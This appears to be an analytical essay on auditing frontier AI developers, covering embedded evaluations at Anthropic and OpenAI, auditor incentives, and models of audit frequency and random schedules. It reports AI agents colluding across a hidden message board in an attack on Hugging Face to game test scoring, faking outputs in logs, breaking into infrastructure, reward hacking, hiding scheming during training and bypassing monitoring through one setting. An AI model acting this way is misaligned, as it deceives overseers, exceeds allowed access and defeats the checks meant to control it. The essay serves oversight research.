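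Whether access mattered more than queries and computing power depended on what the audit tested. Queries and computing power mattered more in estimating how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups of people. Access was decisive when the simulated auditor had to detect a developer that answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In a test of whether four large language models were lying, seeing one internal layer was crucial, while additional data and computing power helped modestly. For kinds of lies not included in the training, more computing power helped, but more access did not always help.

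The test with the substituted responses is the most relevant to concealment, because the developer fed the auditor false evidence. More queries are a good substitute for access if the answers are genuine, but if the developer can tamper with them, the auditor has to see where they come from. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with only remote access did not.

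All of this evidence comes from the laboratory. The researchers knew the right answers in advance, and the models in the tests on fairness and substituted responses were tiny. The researchers also did not vary access to documents and logs. An auditor would look there for an unreported incident, and more computing power would not make up for records the developer did not hand over.

Some of the conflict over trade secrets may have practical solutions. In company mergers, "clean teams" examine confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose similar arrangements for AI auditors, or secure test environments that also prevent the developer from watching the tests, so that it can't prepare its next model for the same questions. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer deny an embedded evaluator's request only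 if it gave the evaluator a specific reason.

### METR at Anthropic, March 2026

METR's three weeks at Anthropic were the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the evaluator, David Rein, substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and that Anthropic staff answered questions and gave feedback throughout. Anthropic had described many of the safeguards in a public report on the risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model sabotaging the company's work, so Rein could also compare the report's claims with the real systems.

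Anthropic fixed some of the vulnerabilities Rein found, one in less than 24 hours. According to METR, none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but not every attack. He also suspected the system contained at least five to 20 "basic" vulnerabilities, which suggests that one skilled person working for three weeks did not find them all.

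He then tested whether Anthropic's agents could exploit such weaknesses. He gave them 16 good and 16 bad ideas for getting round the company's controls and asked them to tell which were which. The best agent was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A human researcher got about 90 per cent on a subset of 12. So the weaknesses were real, but the agents of early March would probably have struggled to exploit them. Rein warned that much of his confidence depended on the agents not knowing how the monitoring worked. Someone testing the model remotely probably could not have reached all of these conclusions.

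METR gave the full 26-page report to Anthropic and a redacted version to some of its own staff. Two months later, it published more detailed findings in a wider report on risks at frontier companies. METR names no regulator among the recipients of the original report. Limiting distribution in this way was reasonable for a pilot meant to improve Anthropic's defences. In an audit meant to deter concealment, however, a finding that reaches only the developer does not lead to a penalty, so *r* would be zero.

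The assessment also fits awkwardly into the assurance levels. It was as short as an AAL-1 audit, but Rein saw live internal systems, which an AAL-1 auditor normally does not. He covered too little of the company for AAL-2. Embedded assessments may prove very good at finding problems in one part of a company while leaving outsiders knowing little about the rest.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026

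*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, investigating the Hugging Face attack after it had happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them under contract.

Six of the seven agreed questions were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier misconduct during training and their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

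The parties also agreed to leave out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were. A regulator would probably want answers to these questions. METR has argued for broader investigations, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies deal with the cause. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR acknowledges that such investigations could take weeks or months.

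The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They questioned how the company had put this set together and noted that it was incomplete. On the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 records from a simple search for agents that had used a particular unauthorised message board. They already had some of these records. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files from that board, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

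The investigators could then check how complete the evidence was. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. They could not have done this with the original 285 records alone. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after two days, as planned, the public would have had an independent report based on evidence that OpenAI selected.

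The investigators could not question the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had also locked away from its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not retrieve it themselves. The agents had also faked outputs in about 7 per cent of the records. These all appeared to be small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler tampering that they had missed.

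They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

The investigators' effort was limited too. Many of the records were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), far more than three people could read in six days. They handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes did not notice for a while, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but are not confident that they would have caught any. An auditor in a regulatory case would need to use a model not made by the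 company under investigation, at least as a check.

The work was also expensive. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000, about what Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the investigators could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A developer that supplies the computing power can influence how thoroughly an auditor investigates, even if it provides every document the auditor requests.

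OpenAI used its right to redact non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. At the top of the report, the investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions. Such a statement is useful because readers who cannot see the missing text at least learn whether the auditor thinks it matters.

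### Why paying for catches can backfire

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to argue that paying auditors for each violation they catch would undermine the market for audits, even though it would give auditors a reason to look harder.

In their model, an auditor either invests in good detection tools or does not. I can call these auditors careful and careless.

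The careless auditor breaks even and detects nothing. The careful one catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, but its costs exceed its revenue by 1. The government cannot tell the two apart, but the companies see which kind they face before deciding whether to develop AI safely.

The government can offer auditors a bounty of 1.2 for catching an unsafe company. Or it can pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back from those that miss an unsafe company, a scheme Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives. The table shows what each auditor earns.

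| What companies do | Careful auditor, bounty | Careless auditor, bounty | Careful auditor, vigilant | Careless auditor, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only under a careful auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the company acts safely when the auditor is careful, so an auditor paid by bounty has nothing to catch and loses 1. Auditors then learn not to invest in careful audits, and companies learn that they can be unsafe. Under vigilant incentives, the careful auditor earns 0.2 for deterring the company, while a careless one has to return its payment.

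The payment must cover the cost of being careful, which means it must exceed *c*/(1 − *m*²), where *c* is the difference in profit between the two kinds of auditor and *m* is the careless auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. With *c* = 1 and *m* = 0, any payment above 1 is enough. If careless auditors caught half of all unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed about 1.33, because they would keep it more often.

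Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually copied their more successful peers. With bounties, no auditor invested in good tools, and companies behaved as if there were no auditors. With vigilant incentives, many but not all auditors invested. The top row of the table suggests that this is because a careless auditor earns more than a careful one once companies are reliably safe. Auditors can then become complacent, and unsafe conduct can return.

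The journal version of *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) adds that the benefits of vigilant incentives were weaker with about 10 AI companies than with 50, and only a handful of companies work at the frontier. Combining vigilant incentives with a bounty scheme also worked less well than using vigilant incentives alone.

The model assumes that the government eventually discovers what the auditor missed. That may happen if an unsafe system causes a public incident, but if the hazard stays hidden, a careless auditor would keep the money. The FRONTIER Act threatens to revoke the licence of a verifier that passes an AI model with inadequate safeguards, and this threat has the same weakness. Someone therefore has to check auditors' work before an incident occurs.

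### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

A field experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence that such checks can work. Plants had to have environmental audits, and each chose and paid its own private auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) compared this system with a reformed one over two years.

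In the reformed system, auditors received their assignments at random instead of being chosen by the plants, and a central fund paid them a set fee. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants, a procedure known as a back-check, so an auditor who invented a reading risked exposure.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. Auditors in the reformed system reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer plants. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution, so better auditing changed the companies' conduct as well as the accuracy of the audit reports.

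Plants in the reformed group got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might not get the same results.

A second team can check a smokestack reading by measuring the same chimney, but two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether an AI model's safeguard is adequate. Some parts of an AI audit are closer to a pollution reading. A second team could check whether a test environment was isolated on a given date, or whether a sample of internal incident records matched the reports the developer filed.

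### Who should choose and pay the auditor

When a developer chooses its auditor, as Illinois will allow, it can pick a lenient one and replace a strict one. If strict firms lose clients and lenient firms gain them, audits will become more lenient on average even if no individual auditor changes a finding. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this concern is serious, at least where auditors face little penalty for being wrong.

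An auditor can depend on a developer for access as well as for money, and central payment would only address the money. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it needs developers to keep inviting it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew they might discourage developers from bringing in outside investigators, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and their candour is a reason to trust them more than an auditor who never mentions the problem.

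Brundage and colleagues argue that with an industry of private auditors, audits would not depend entirely on the state for technical skill and capacity. Speed is another argument for private auditors, and the OpenAI investigation supports it. The investigators started work at OpenAI's offices on 29 July, the day they agreed the terms, and published their report on 26 August. Few government agencies could put together a team with the right skills that quickly.

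Bova and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model in which private auditors with vigilant incentives balance safety against excessive regulation better than a government that regulates companies directly. The result assumes, among other things, that the government monitors well enough to know when auditors have failed. A state too weak to audit developers may also be unable to supervise their auditors, though supervision should require fewer people.

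These arguments are mostly about who does the audits, but the case against the current arrangement is about who selects, pays and checks the auditors. The Gujarat reform kept private auditors but no longer let the plants choose or pay them. A regulator could do the same in AI by charging developers a levy, assigning auditors from an approved list, and giving those auditors a legal right of access without an invitation.

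Brundage and colleagues propose measures that would partly protect auditors' independence. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from industry, and work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose an oversight body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

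Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI than in Gujarat because few organisations can audit a frontier developer. With only three or four candidates, a random draw might pick one that has the wrong expertise or has recently worked for a competitor. Regulators could assign teams drawn from several organisations, but they would have to watch for confidential information leaking from one developer to another.

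Back-checks would be easier to start with. Suppose six developers each had an AAL-2 audit every year and a second team repeated one of the six audits, chosen at random. At $1 million per audit, this would raise the annual bill from about $6 million to $7 million. Repeating only the most easily checked parts would cost less. The audit duty would need to explicitly require developers to admit the second team.

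## How often audits must happen

Auditing more often costs more but uncovers hazards sooner. The best interval depends on how quickly new hazards arise, how much harm they do before an audit finds them, and what each audit costs.

### Calculating the best interval

Suppose a regulator audits a developer every *T* years and each audit costs *c*, so that audits cost *c*/*T* a year. Hazards arise at an average rate of λ a year, at times unrelated to the audit dates, and each does harm *h* for every year it stays concealed. If every audit finds everything, a hazard stays concealed until the next audit, which is on average half an interval away. The total yearly cost is therefore

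*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the saving from a slightly longer interval equals the extra harm, or *c*/*T*² = λ*h*/2. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(λ*h*)).

With invented values of *c* = 5, λ = 1 and *h* = 40, the best interval is √(10/40), or half a year. The table compares it with other intervals and shows what happens if hazards arise four times as fast.

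| Interval | Audits, per year | Harm, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 1 | Harm, λ = 4 | Total, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 20 | 25 | 80 | 85 |
| 6 months | 10 | 10 | **20** | 40 | 50 |
| 3 months | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20 | **40** |
| 1 month | 60 | 1.7 | 61.7 | 6.7 | 66.7 |

When hazards arise four times as fast, the best interval halves to three months. A regulator that kept to annual audits would face a total cost of 85, more than double the minimum. Smaller errors in the interval matter much less. With λ = 1, auditing every year or every three months raises the total cost only a quarter above the minimum. This is reassuring because nobody can estimate *h* precisely for a frontier developer.

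The formula also gives the level of harm at which a given interval is best. If a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million, the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues give, an annual audit like the one in Illinois is best only if λ*h* is $2 million. This means that a year's new hazards would do about $2 million of expected harm for each year they stayed concealed, which seems low for companies whose agents have already broken into other firms' systems. If λ*h* were $200 million, the best interval would be about five weeks. One team could not repeat a months-long audit that often, and there may not be enough auditors for several teams.

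Slow reporting adds harm that more frequent audits cannot remove. In the example with λ = 1, if the report takes three months and the developer fixes a hazard only when the report arrives, the extra harm is 10 a year whatever the interval between audits. That is as much as the regulator spends on audits at the best interval.

The calculation leaves out deterrence. It also assumes that hazards arise at times unrelated to the audits, which may be false if the developer knows the dates.

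### Which findings go out of date

An auditor who tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July would have known little about GPT-6.1 Astra, whose rollout the company halted less than three months later.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that major models come out about every 110 days and that the computing power used to train them doubles about every six months. At those rates, a developer would release about three models between two annual audits, and training would use four times as much computing power by the second audit. The estimates rest on data from 2025 or earlier, so they are only a rough guide to the pace in 2026.

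Threats can change just as quickly. According to Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that humans were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. If an audit of Anthropic's misuse safeguards had finished in September, it could have tested them against the wrong kind of attack.

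A model's behaviour can change even within one training run. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 model, whose output initially mentioned a possible test in 2 per cent of cases. By the end of one phase of training, it did so in over 20 per cent. A model that identifies a possible test may behave better than usual, so an early result might be a poor guide to the finished model's behaviour.

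Gomez and colleagues study internal audit, in which a company's own auditors check its controls and report to the board, but their account of how quickly findings go out of date also applies to outside audits. The table combines that account with the audit frequencies that Brundage and colleagues suggest.

| Subject of the finding | What makes it out of date | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A model's dangerous capabilities and resistance to misuse | A new model, more training, or a new way round the safeguards | After each major training run or release |
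| Settings, behaviour of the public interface, patterns of use | Routine software changes, sometimes daily | Continuous automated monitoring |
| Security and incident response | Changes to infrastructure or staff | Every six or 12 months |
| Board oversight, power to stop a release, safety culture | Reorganisation or rapid hiring | Every six or 12 months |

Some findings from METR's March assessment of Anthropic would go out of date sooner than others. The assessment found that Anthropic's agents were poor judges of ways around its controls, but a more capable model could change that. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring software covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting removed the label and let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring entirely. That finding would hold until someone changed the software, even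 if Anthropic released new models in the meantime.

Findings about governance last longest, but they are not permanent. Gomez and colleagues note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and new departments may not follow established procedures. A governance finding can also be accurate but misleading. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, so an auditor who read only the policies might have passed the company every year, even though it failed to patch known vulnerabilities.

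As one remedy, Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the model version, safety settings and deployment method it covers. A significant change would downgrade the certificate or flag it for review. Information security and aviation already have similar rules, but experts do not agree on how large a change in an AI model's capability should count as significant. The auditor would never finish if every small update counted, but a developer could change a great deal without a new review if the rule covered only new model names.

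### What repeating an imperfect audit achieves

Few audits will find every concealed hazard. Suppose each audit has a 32% chance of finding a particular hazard, independent of the others. The chance that three audits all miss it is 0.68³, or about 31.4%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 68.6%.

With annual audits, though, the third might come almost three years after the hazard arose. On average, a hazard would stay concealed for *T* × (1/*d* − 1/2), where *d* is the probability that an audit detects it. This is half an interval when *d* = 1, as before, and about 2.6 intervals when *d* = 0.32. Using this longer delay in the first example (*c* = 5, λ = 1, *h* = 40) shortens the best interval from six months to about 2.6 months and raises the lowest possible yearly cost from 20 to about 46.

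Better audits may be worth more than more frequent ones. If doubling the cost of each audit also doubled *d* to 0.64, the lowest yearly cost would fall to about 41, with an audit roughly every six months. No one has measured whether doubling the budget would double detection for AI.

The weakest assumption here is that successive audits are independent. Suppose an auditor can reach only 40 per cent of the places where a hazard might be, and detects a hazard in those places 80 per cent of the time. The chance of detection in the first audit is still 0.32, but repeating the audit now adds very little.

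| Audits so far | Chance of detection if audits are independent | Chance if the auditor can never reach 60 per cent of hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.384 |
| 3 | 0.686 | 0.397 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.4 |

The second case is probably more realistic when a developer is deliberately concealing something. An auditor who relies on the developer's list of systems will miss the same unlisted system every year. The developer also learns where the auditor looked last time, so the chance of detection could fall with each audit.

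Automated tests can make the same mistake each time they run. Anthropic built a model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus" that sought rewards from its training process instead of doing tasks as intended. Charnock and colleagues report that the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, but the company's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in it. Running those tests more often would probably not have helped.

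Repeated audits therefore need to differ. A regulator could change the team, the method or the sample of records. Charnock and colleagues recommend checking findings against direct tests of the developer's systems, conversations with staff, and documents. An interview might reveal a system missing from the official list, and adding that system to the next audit would help more than reading the same list again.

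### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

Audit frequency also matters to other developers. In September, Dario Amodei called for slowing the development of AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. A company that slows down has to worry that a rival is secretly pulling ahead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms that care only about profit would voluntarily hold back, and how hidden progress affects whether they do.

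In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between those two. There is no risk unless the more advanced firm's technology moves ahead of safety knowledge. If it does, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Mutual restraint, which they call pacing, means both firms develop at speed *g*.

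They then add a lag *L* between when a firm builds a model internally and when it deploys the model, which is when the rival first sees it. A firm that secretly starts racing pulls ahead of its rival at a speed of 1 − *g* for the whole lag, building a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). Once the rival finds out, it races too, but both firms are then at top speed, so the lead never shrinks. A longer lag makes cheating more profitable because it makes this permanent lead larger.

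Let *P* be the value to a firm of restraint by both sides, and *B*(*L*) the value of cheating against a rival that holds back for a time *L* and then races. In the middle range of risk, restraint is sustainable only if

*L* ≤ *L*\*, where *B*(*L*\*) = *P*.

The rival must detect the cheating before the cheater's lead is worth more than continued cooperation. The value of restraint is *P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), where *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits.

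The limit *L*\* depends on how dangerous racing is. Take the simplest case, in which the risk of disaster is a constant *k* whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. Applying the formulas with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, values that Fudenberg and Koh use in one of their illustrations, gives these limits:

| Risk of disaster *k* | Longest lag at which restraint can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None, because racing pays too well |
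| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

The units of time are arbitrary, so 0.27 does not mean about three months. The boundaries at 0.5 and 1 come from (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. Between these boundaries, greater danger lets the firms tolerate longer lags because cheating puts the cheater's own profits at risk.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress before deployment. For periodic audits, the relevant lag is the worst case. A firm that started racing the day after an audit could hide it until the next audit's report, unless it deployed the model sooner. The interval between audits, *T*, plus the time the auditor takes to report would therefore have to be no longer than *L*\*. An annual audit with a report a month later could leave a rival unaware of the racing for 13 months.

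Current audit rules would not necessarily give rivals this information. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its safety framework without disclosing how capable its newest internal model is, which the company may consider a trade secret. To support mutual restraint, the auditor would need to publish some measure of internal progress, or at least confirm that the company had stayed below an agreed limit.

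The model has no regulator, fines or concealed safety incidents, and its audits are free and miss nothing. It treats capability as a single number, which the rival learns precisely when the lag ends. It also assumes that a hidden AI model creates no risk until the firm deploys it, which fits badly with the Hugging Face attack. A short lag makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because at every lag both firms racing is also an equilibrium (an outcome from which neither firm gains by changing course alone).

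In an earlier model by the same economists, faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop development permanently and that learn only after a random delay that the other has stopped. If the news travels too slowly, neither firm may ever stop. But faster news can make each firm more willing to wait for proof that the other has stopped. When the firms moderately trust each other's rationality, faster detection can break an agreement to stop immediately, and the agreement becomes workable again only when detection is very fast. Moving from annual to quarterly reports might therefore do less good than expected, or even do harm. No one has tested this on real AI developers.

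### Periodic and event-triggered audits

Periodic audits are predictable, so developers and auditors can plan staff and budgets around them. They also happen when nothing seems wrong, so they can find hazards that cause no visible incident. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. Formal audits more than once a year are rare even in high-risk industries.

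The main reason to limit frequent audits is the burden on the people being audited. A formal internal audit often takes several weeks of preparation, fieldwork and reporting. Engineers have to give interviews, find documents and report on earlier fixes, and some would otherwise be working on safety. Gomez and colleagues would therefore reserve quarterly or six-monthly audits for the highest-risk areas and for follow-up after serious incidents. Repeated checks can show whether a fix still works after the model changes.

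Event-triggered audits concentrate effort when new hazards are most likely. A new model, an unexpected gain in capability or a serious incident can all raise λ suddenly, making it risky to wait for the annual visit. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and give limited assurance about one urgent question. These reviews are faster than a full audit, but they may need time from the same engineers who are dealing with the incident.

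An audit triggered by a model's release can come too late. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that signs of scheming (pretending to follow instructions while pursuing another goal) can increase during training and then disappear from view, because the model stops stating its reasoning openly. An evaluator who saw only the released version could miss them. Testing saved versions of the model while training continues would address this without delaying the release. Audits triggered by training would also cover models that the company never intends to release.

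Events that only the developer can see are poor triggers for audits, because a company can avoid the audit by concealing the event. In the case of OpenAI's agents and the German wiki site, a rule requiring an audit after each disclosed incident would not have led to one until a journalist found the story. Event triggers work better when someone else can observe the event, or when a periodic audit later checks whether the company reported every triggering event.

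### What continuous auditing offers and what it costs

Continuous auditing can mean software that constantly checks a developer's systems, or auditors who work permanently at the developer. Software is best for simple questions with clear answers, such as whether logging is on or whether a test environment can reach the internet. Gomez and colleagues point out that it can spare staff from repeated requests for records. Once the software is running, each extra check costs very little. In the interval formula, cutting *c* from 5 to 0.05 while keeping λ = 1 and *h* = 40 shortens the best interval from six months to about 18 days.

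That comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software, which takes specialists that many internal audit teams lack. Someone also has to check the software itself, and perhaps the tools used to check it. In practice, a periodic human review could end this chain of checks, for instance by planting a known fault to see whether the software detects it.

People on site can investigate what the software was not built to detect. Charnock and colleagues argue that a permanent arrangement would let evaluators follow up on new concerns and test whether old fixes still work. Evaluators could also start faster after an incident, because they would already know the systems and have agreed their access rights. That speed would be valuable if an important internal model might exist for only a few weeks.

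Audits take up the developer's staff time, because employees must grant and supervise access, answer questions and explain systems that outsiders may take weeks to understand. Evaluators who attack a live monitoring system can also set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Standard contracts, a dedicated contact person and labels on the evaluators' test activity would reduce the workload and disruption, though the labels would have to be hidden from the staff whose response is being tested.

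The longer evaluators stay, the greater the security risk. They may come across trade secrets, and what they learn about the safeguards could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising their work and limiting what they can take off site. Having evaluators work on the company's own devices also makes it harder for data to leave. But a developer that supervises every query can see what the evaluator is looking for, so tight security may make concealment easier.

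Auditors who stay for years may also grow too close to the company. They may come to share the staff's assumptions, hesitate to embarrass colleagues or hope for a job there. They could also judge safeguards they helped to design. Gomez and colleagues raise that concern about internal auditors who come from a company's technical teams, and it applies equally to an embedded evaluator who recommends a fix and later certifies it.

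Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but the regulator would lose some of the company-specific knowledge that makes them useful. Charnock and colleagues report that, according to METR, some of the vulnerabilities it found at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. A regulator could replace part of the team each year, so that newcomers learn the systems from evaluators who already know them. It could also assign someone who did not recommend a fix to certify it.

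## Fixed, random and undisclosed schedules

Illinois developers will know when their annual audit is coming because they will book it themselves. If a regulator sets the dates, it has to decide how much to tell the developer. Under a fixed schedule, the regulator publishes the dates, say the first week of every March. Under a random schedule, it publishes the rule for drawing dates, such as a one-in-twelve chance each month, but keeps the dates secret. Under an undisclosed schedule, the rule is secret too, so the developer has to guess how likely an audit is.

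Random and undisclosed schedules both allow surprise audits. Under a random schedule, the developer knows the audit probability *q* and can work out whether concealment is worth the risk, while under an undisclosed schedule it has to estimate *q* from experience and rumour. The EU's schedule is the closest current example of an undisclosed one, because developers cannot tell how often the AI Office intends to examine them, although they get notice of each evaluation.

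The regulator also has to decide how much notice to give. It could pick the audit date at random and still warn the developer three weeks ahead. Three weeks is too short to retrain a model but long enough to switch on neglected monitoring, so notice affects findings about monitoring more than findings about the model itself.

### Good conduct before the audit, poor conduct after it

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a company that profits from a reputation for quality. Quality is either high or low and changes partly by chance, but effort makes high quality more likely. Only an inspection reveals the current quality. The regulator publishes the result but does not impose fines.

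In this model, effort pays only if its effect lasts until the next inspection. Suppose the effect wears off at a rate *w* a year and the company discounts future income at a rate *r*. If the next inspection is *t* years away, effort today is worth only a fraction exp(−(*r* + *w*)*t*) of what it would be worth on the day of the inspection. The company makes the effort as long as this fraction is at least

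*z* = *k*(*r* + *w*)/*w*,

where *k* is the cost of effort as a share of the extra income that a reputation for high quality brings.

When the company knows the inspection date, the fraction is lowest just after an inspection and rises as the next one approaches. Suppose inspections are annual, with *r* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.4. If the effect of effort lasts about a year (*w* = 1), the company neglects quality for the first three months after each inspection and works for the remaining nine. If the effect lasts about two months (*w* = 6), it neglects quality for ten months and works for less than two. Varas and colleagues call this pattern window dressing.

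The effects of some safety work at AI developers probably wear off slowly, and others very quickly. A well-designed security system might protect a company for years, but a company can stop reviewing its monitoring alerts overnight. If a single setting lets agents bypass the monitoring, as METR found at Anthropic, a dishonest developer could correct the setting the day before an audit and change it back the day after.

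A known audit date also makes it easier for a developer to hide risky work. The developer could run a risky internal experiment in February and shut it down before the auditors arrive in March. The audit's detection probability *d* for that experiment would then be low, however skilled the auditors were.

### What randomness costs

Random dates reduce or remove the safe period after an audit, but they also make hazards wait longer for discovery. Suppose there is one audit a year on average and a hazard arises at a random time. It is more likely to arise in a long gap between audits than in a short one, in proportion to the length of the gap, and on average it then waits for half of that gap. If *G* is the length of a gap and E means the average, the average wait is therefore

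E[*G*²] / (2 × E[*G*]).

With fixed dates, every gap is one year. The average wait is 1/2 of a year, or six months.

Suppose the regulator draws one date at random in each calendar year. If this year's date falls a fraction *U* of the way through the year and next year's a fraction *V*, the gap between them is 1 + *V* − *U*. The average gap is still one year. Each date has a variance of 1/12, so the gap has a variance of 1/6, and E[*G*²] is 1 + 1/6 = 7/6. Half of that is 7/12 of a year, or seven months.

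The last option is a constant random rate, under which an audit is equally likely every day, however recently the last one took place. The gaps then follow an exponential distribution with an average of one year, for which E[*G*²] is 2, so the average wait is a full year. The wait is as long as the average gap because a hazard faces the same average wait whether it arises the day after an audit or months later.

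| Schedule | Average wait | Chance of waiting over a year | Longest wait | What the developer knows after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed annual date | 6 months | None | 12 months | Safe for a year |
| One random date in each calendar year | 7 months | 17% | Almost 24 months | Safe until 31 December |
| Constant random rate | 12 months | 37% | No limit | Never safe |

Auditing a developer on one random date in each calendar year adds only a month to the average wait, compared with a fixed annual date. But a developer audited in February knows that it won't be audited again for at least ten months, and one that reaches December without an audit knows that one is coming within weeks. The regulator could reduce the first problem by keeping a small chance of a second audit in the same year.

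The longer wait also raises the total cost. In the earlier example of the best audit interval, the lowest total yearly cost was 20, with an audit every six months. If audits occur at random at a constant rate, the best average interval shortens to about 4.2 months and the lowest cost rises to about 28. Random audits are justified only if they improve the developer's conduct enough to make up for that difference.

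### When fixed reviews are best and when random inspections are

Varas and colleagues compare fixed and random schedules in a model where the regulator has two reasons to inspect. It may value the information itself, perhaps because it can act on a bad result, and it wants the company to make an effort at all times.

Suppose the company would behave well whether or not it was inspected, so only the information from inspections matters. Immediately after an inspection, the regulator knows the quality and would learn nothing from another visit, but its uncertainty grows with time. It should inspect again once the value of learning justifies the cost. The delay until then is always the same for a given result at the last inspection, so the regulator should use fixed reviews.

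If the regulator cares only about effort, fixed reviews are wasteful. They have to be frequent enough to motivate the company on the day after an inspection, when its incentive is weakest, and so they motivate it more than necessary on every other day. A constant random rate *m* gives the same incentive every day. The average value of today's effort is then a fraction *m*/(*m* + *r* + *w*) of its value on inspection day. Setting this equal to *z* gives the lowest rate that works:

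*m* = (*r* + *w*) × *z*/(1 − *z*).

Varas and colleagues illustrate their model with *r* = 0.1, *w* = 1 and *k* = 0.2, which makes *z* 0.22. If the unit of time is a year, the regulator has to hold fixed reviews at least every 16.5 months to keep the company working. Random inspections can come every 39 months on average, so the regulator needs fewer than half as many. But if a problem arises at a random time, the next inspection would be about 39 months away on average, compared with about eight months under fixed reviews.

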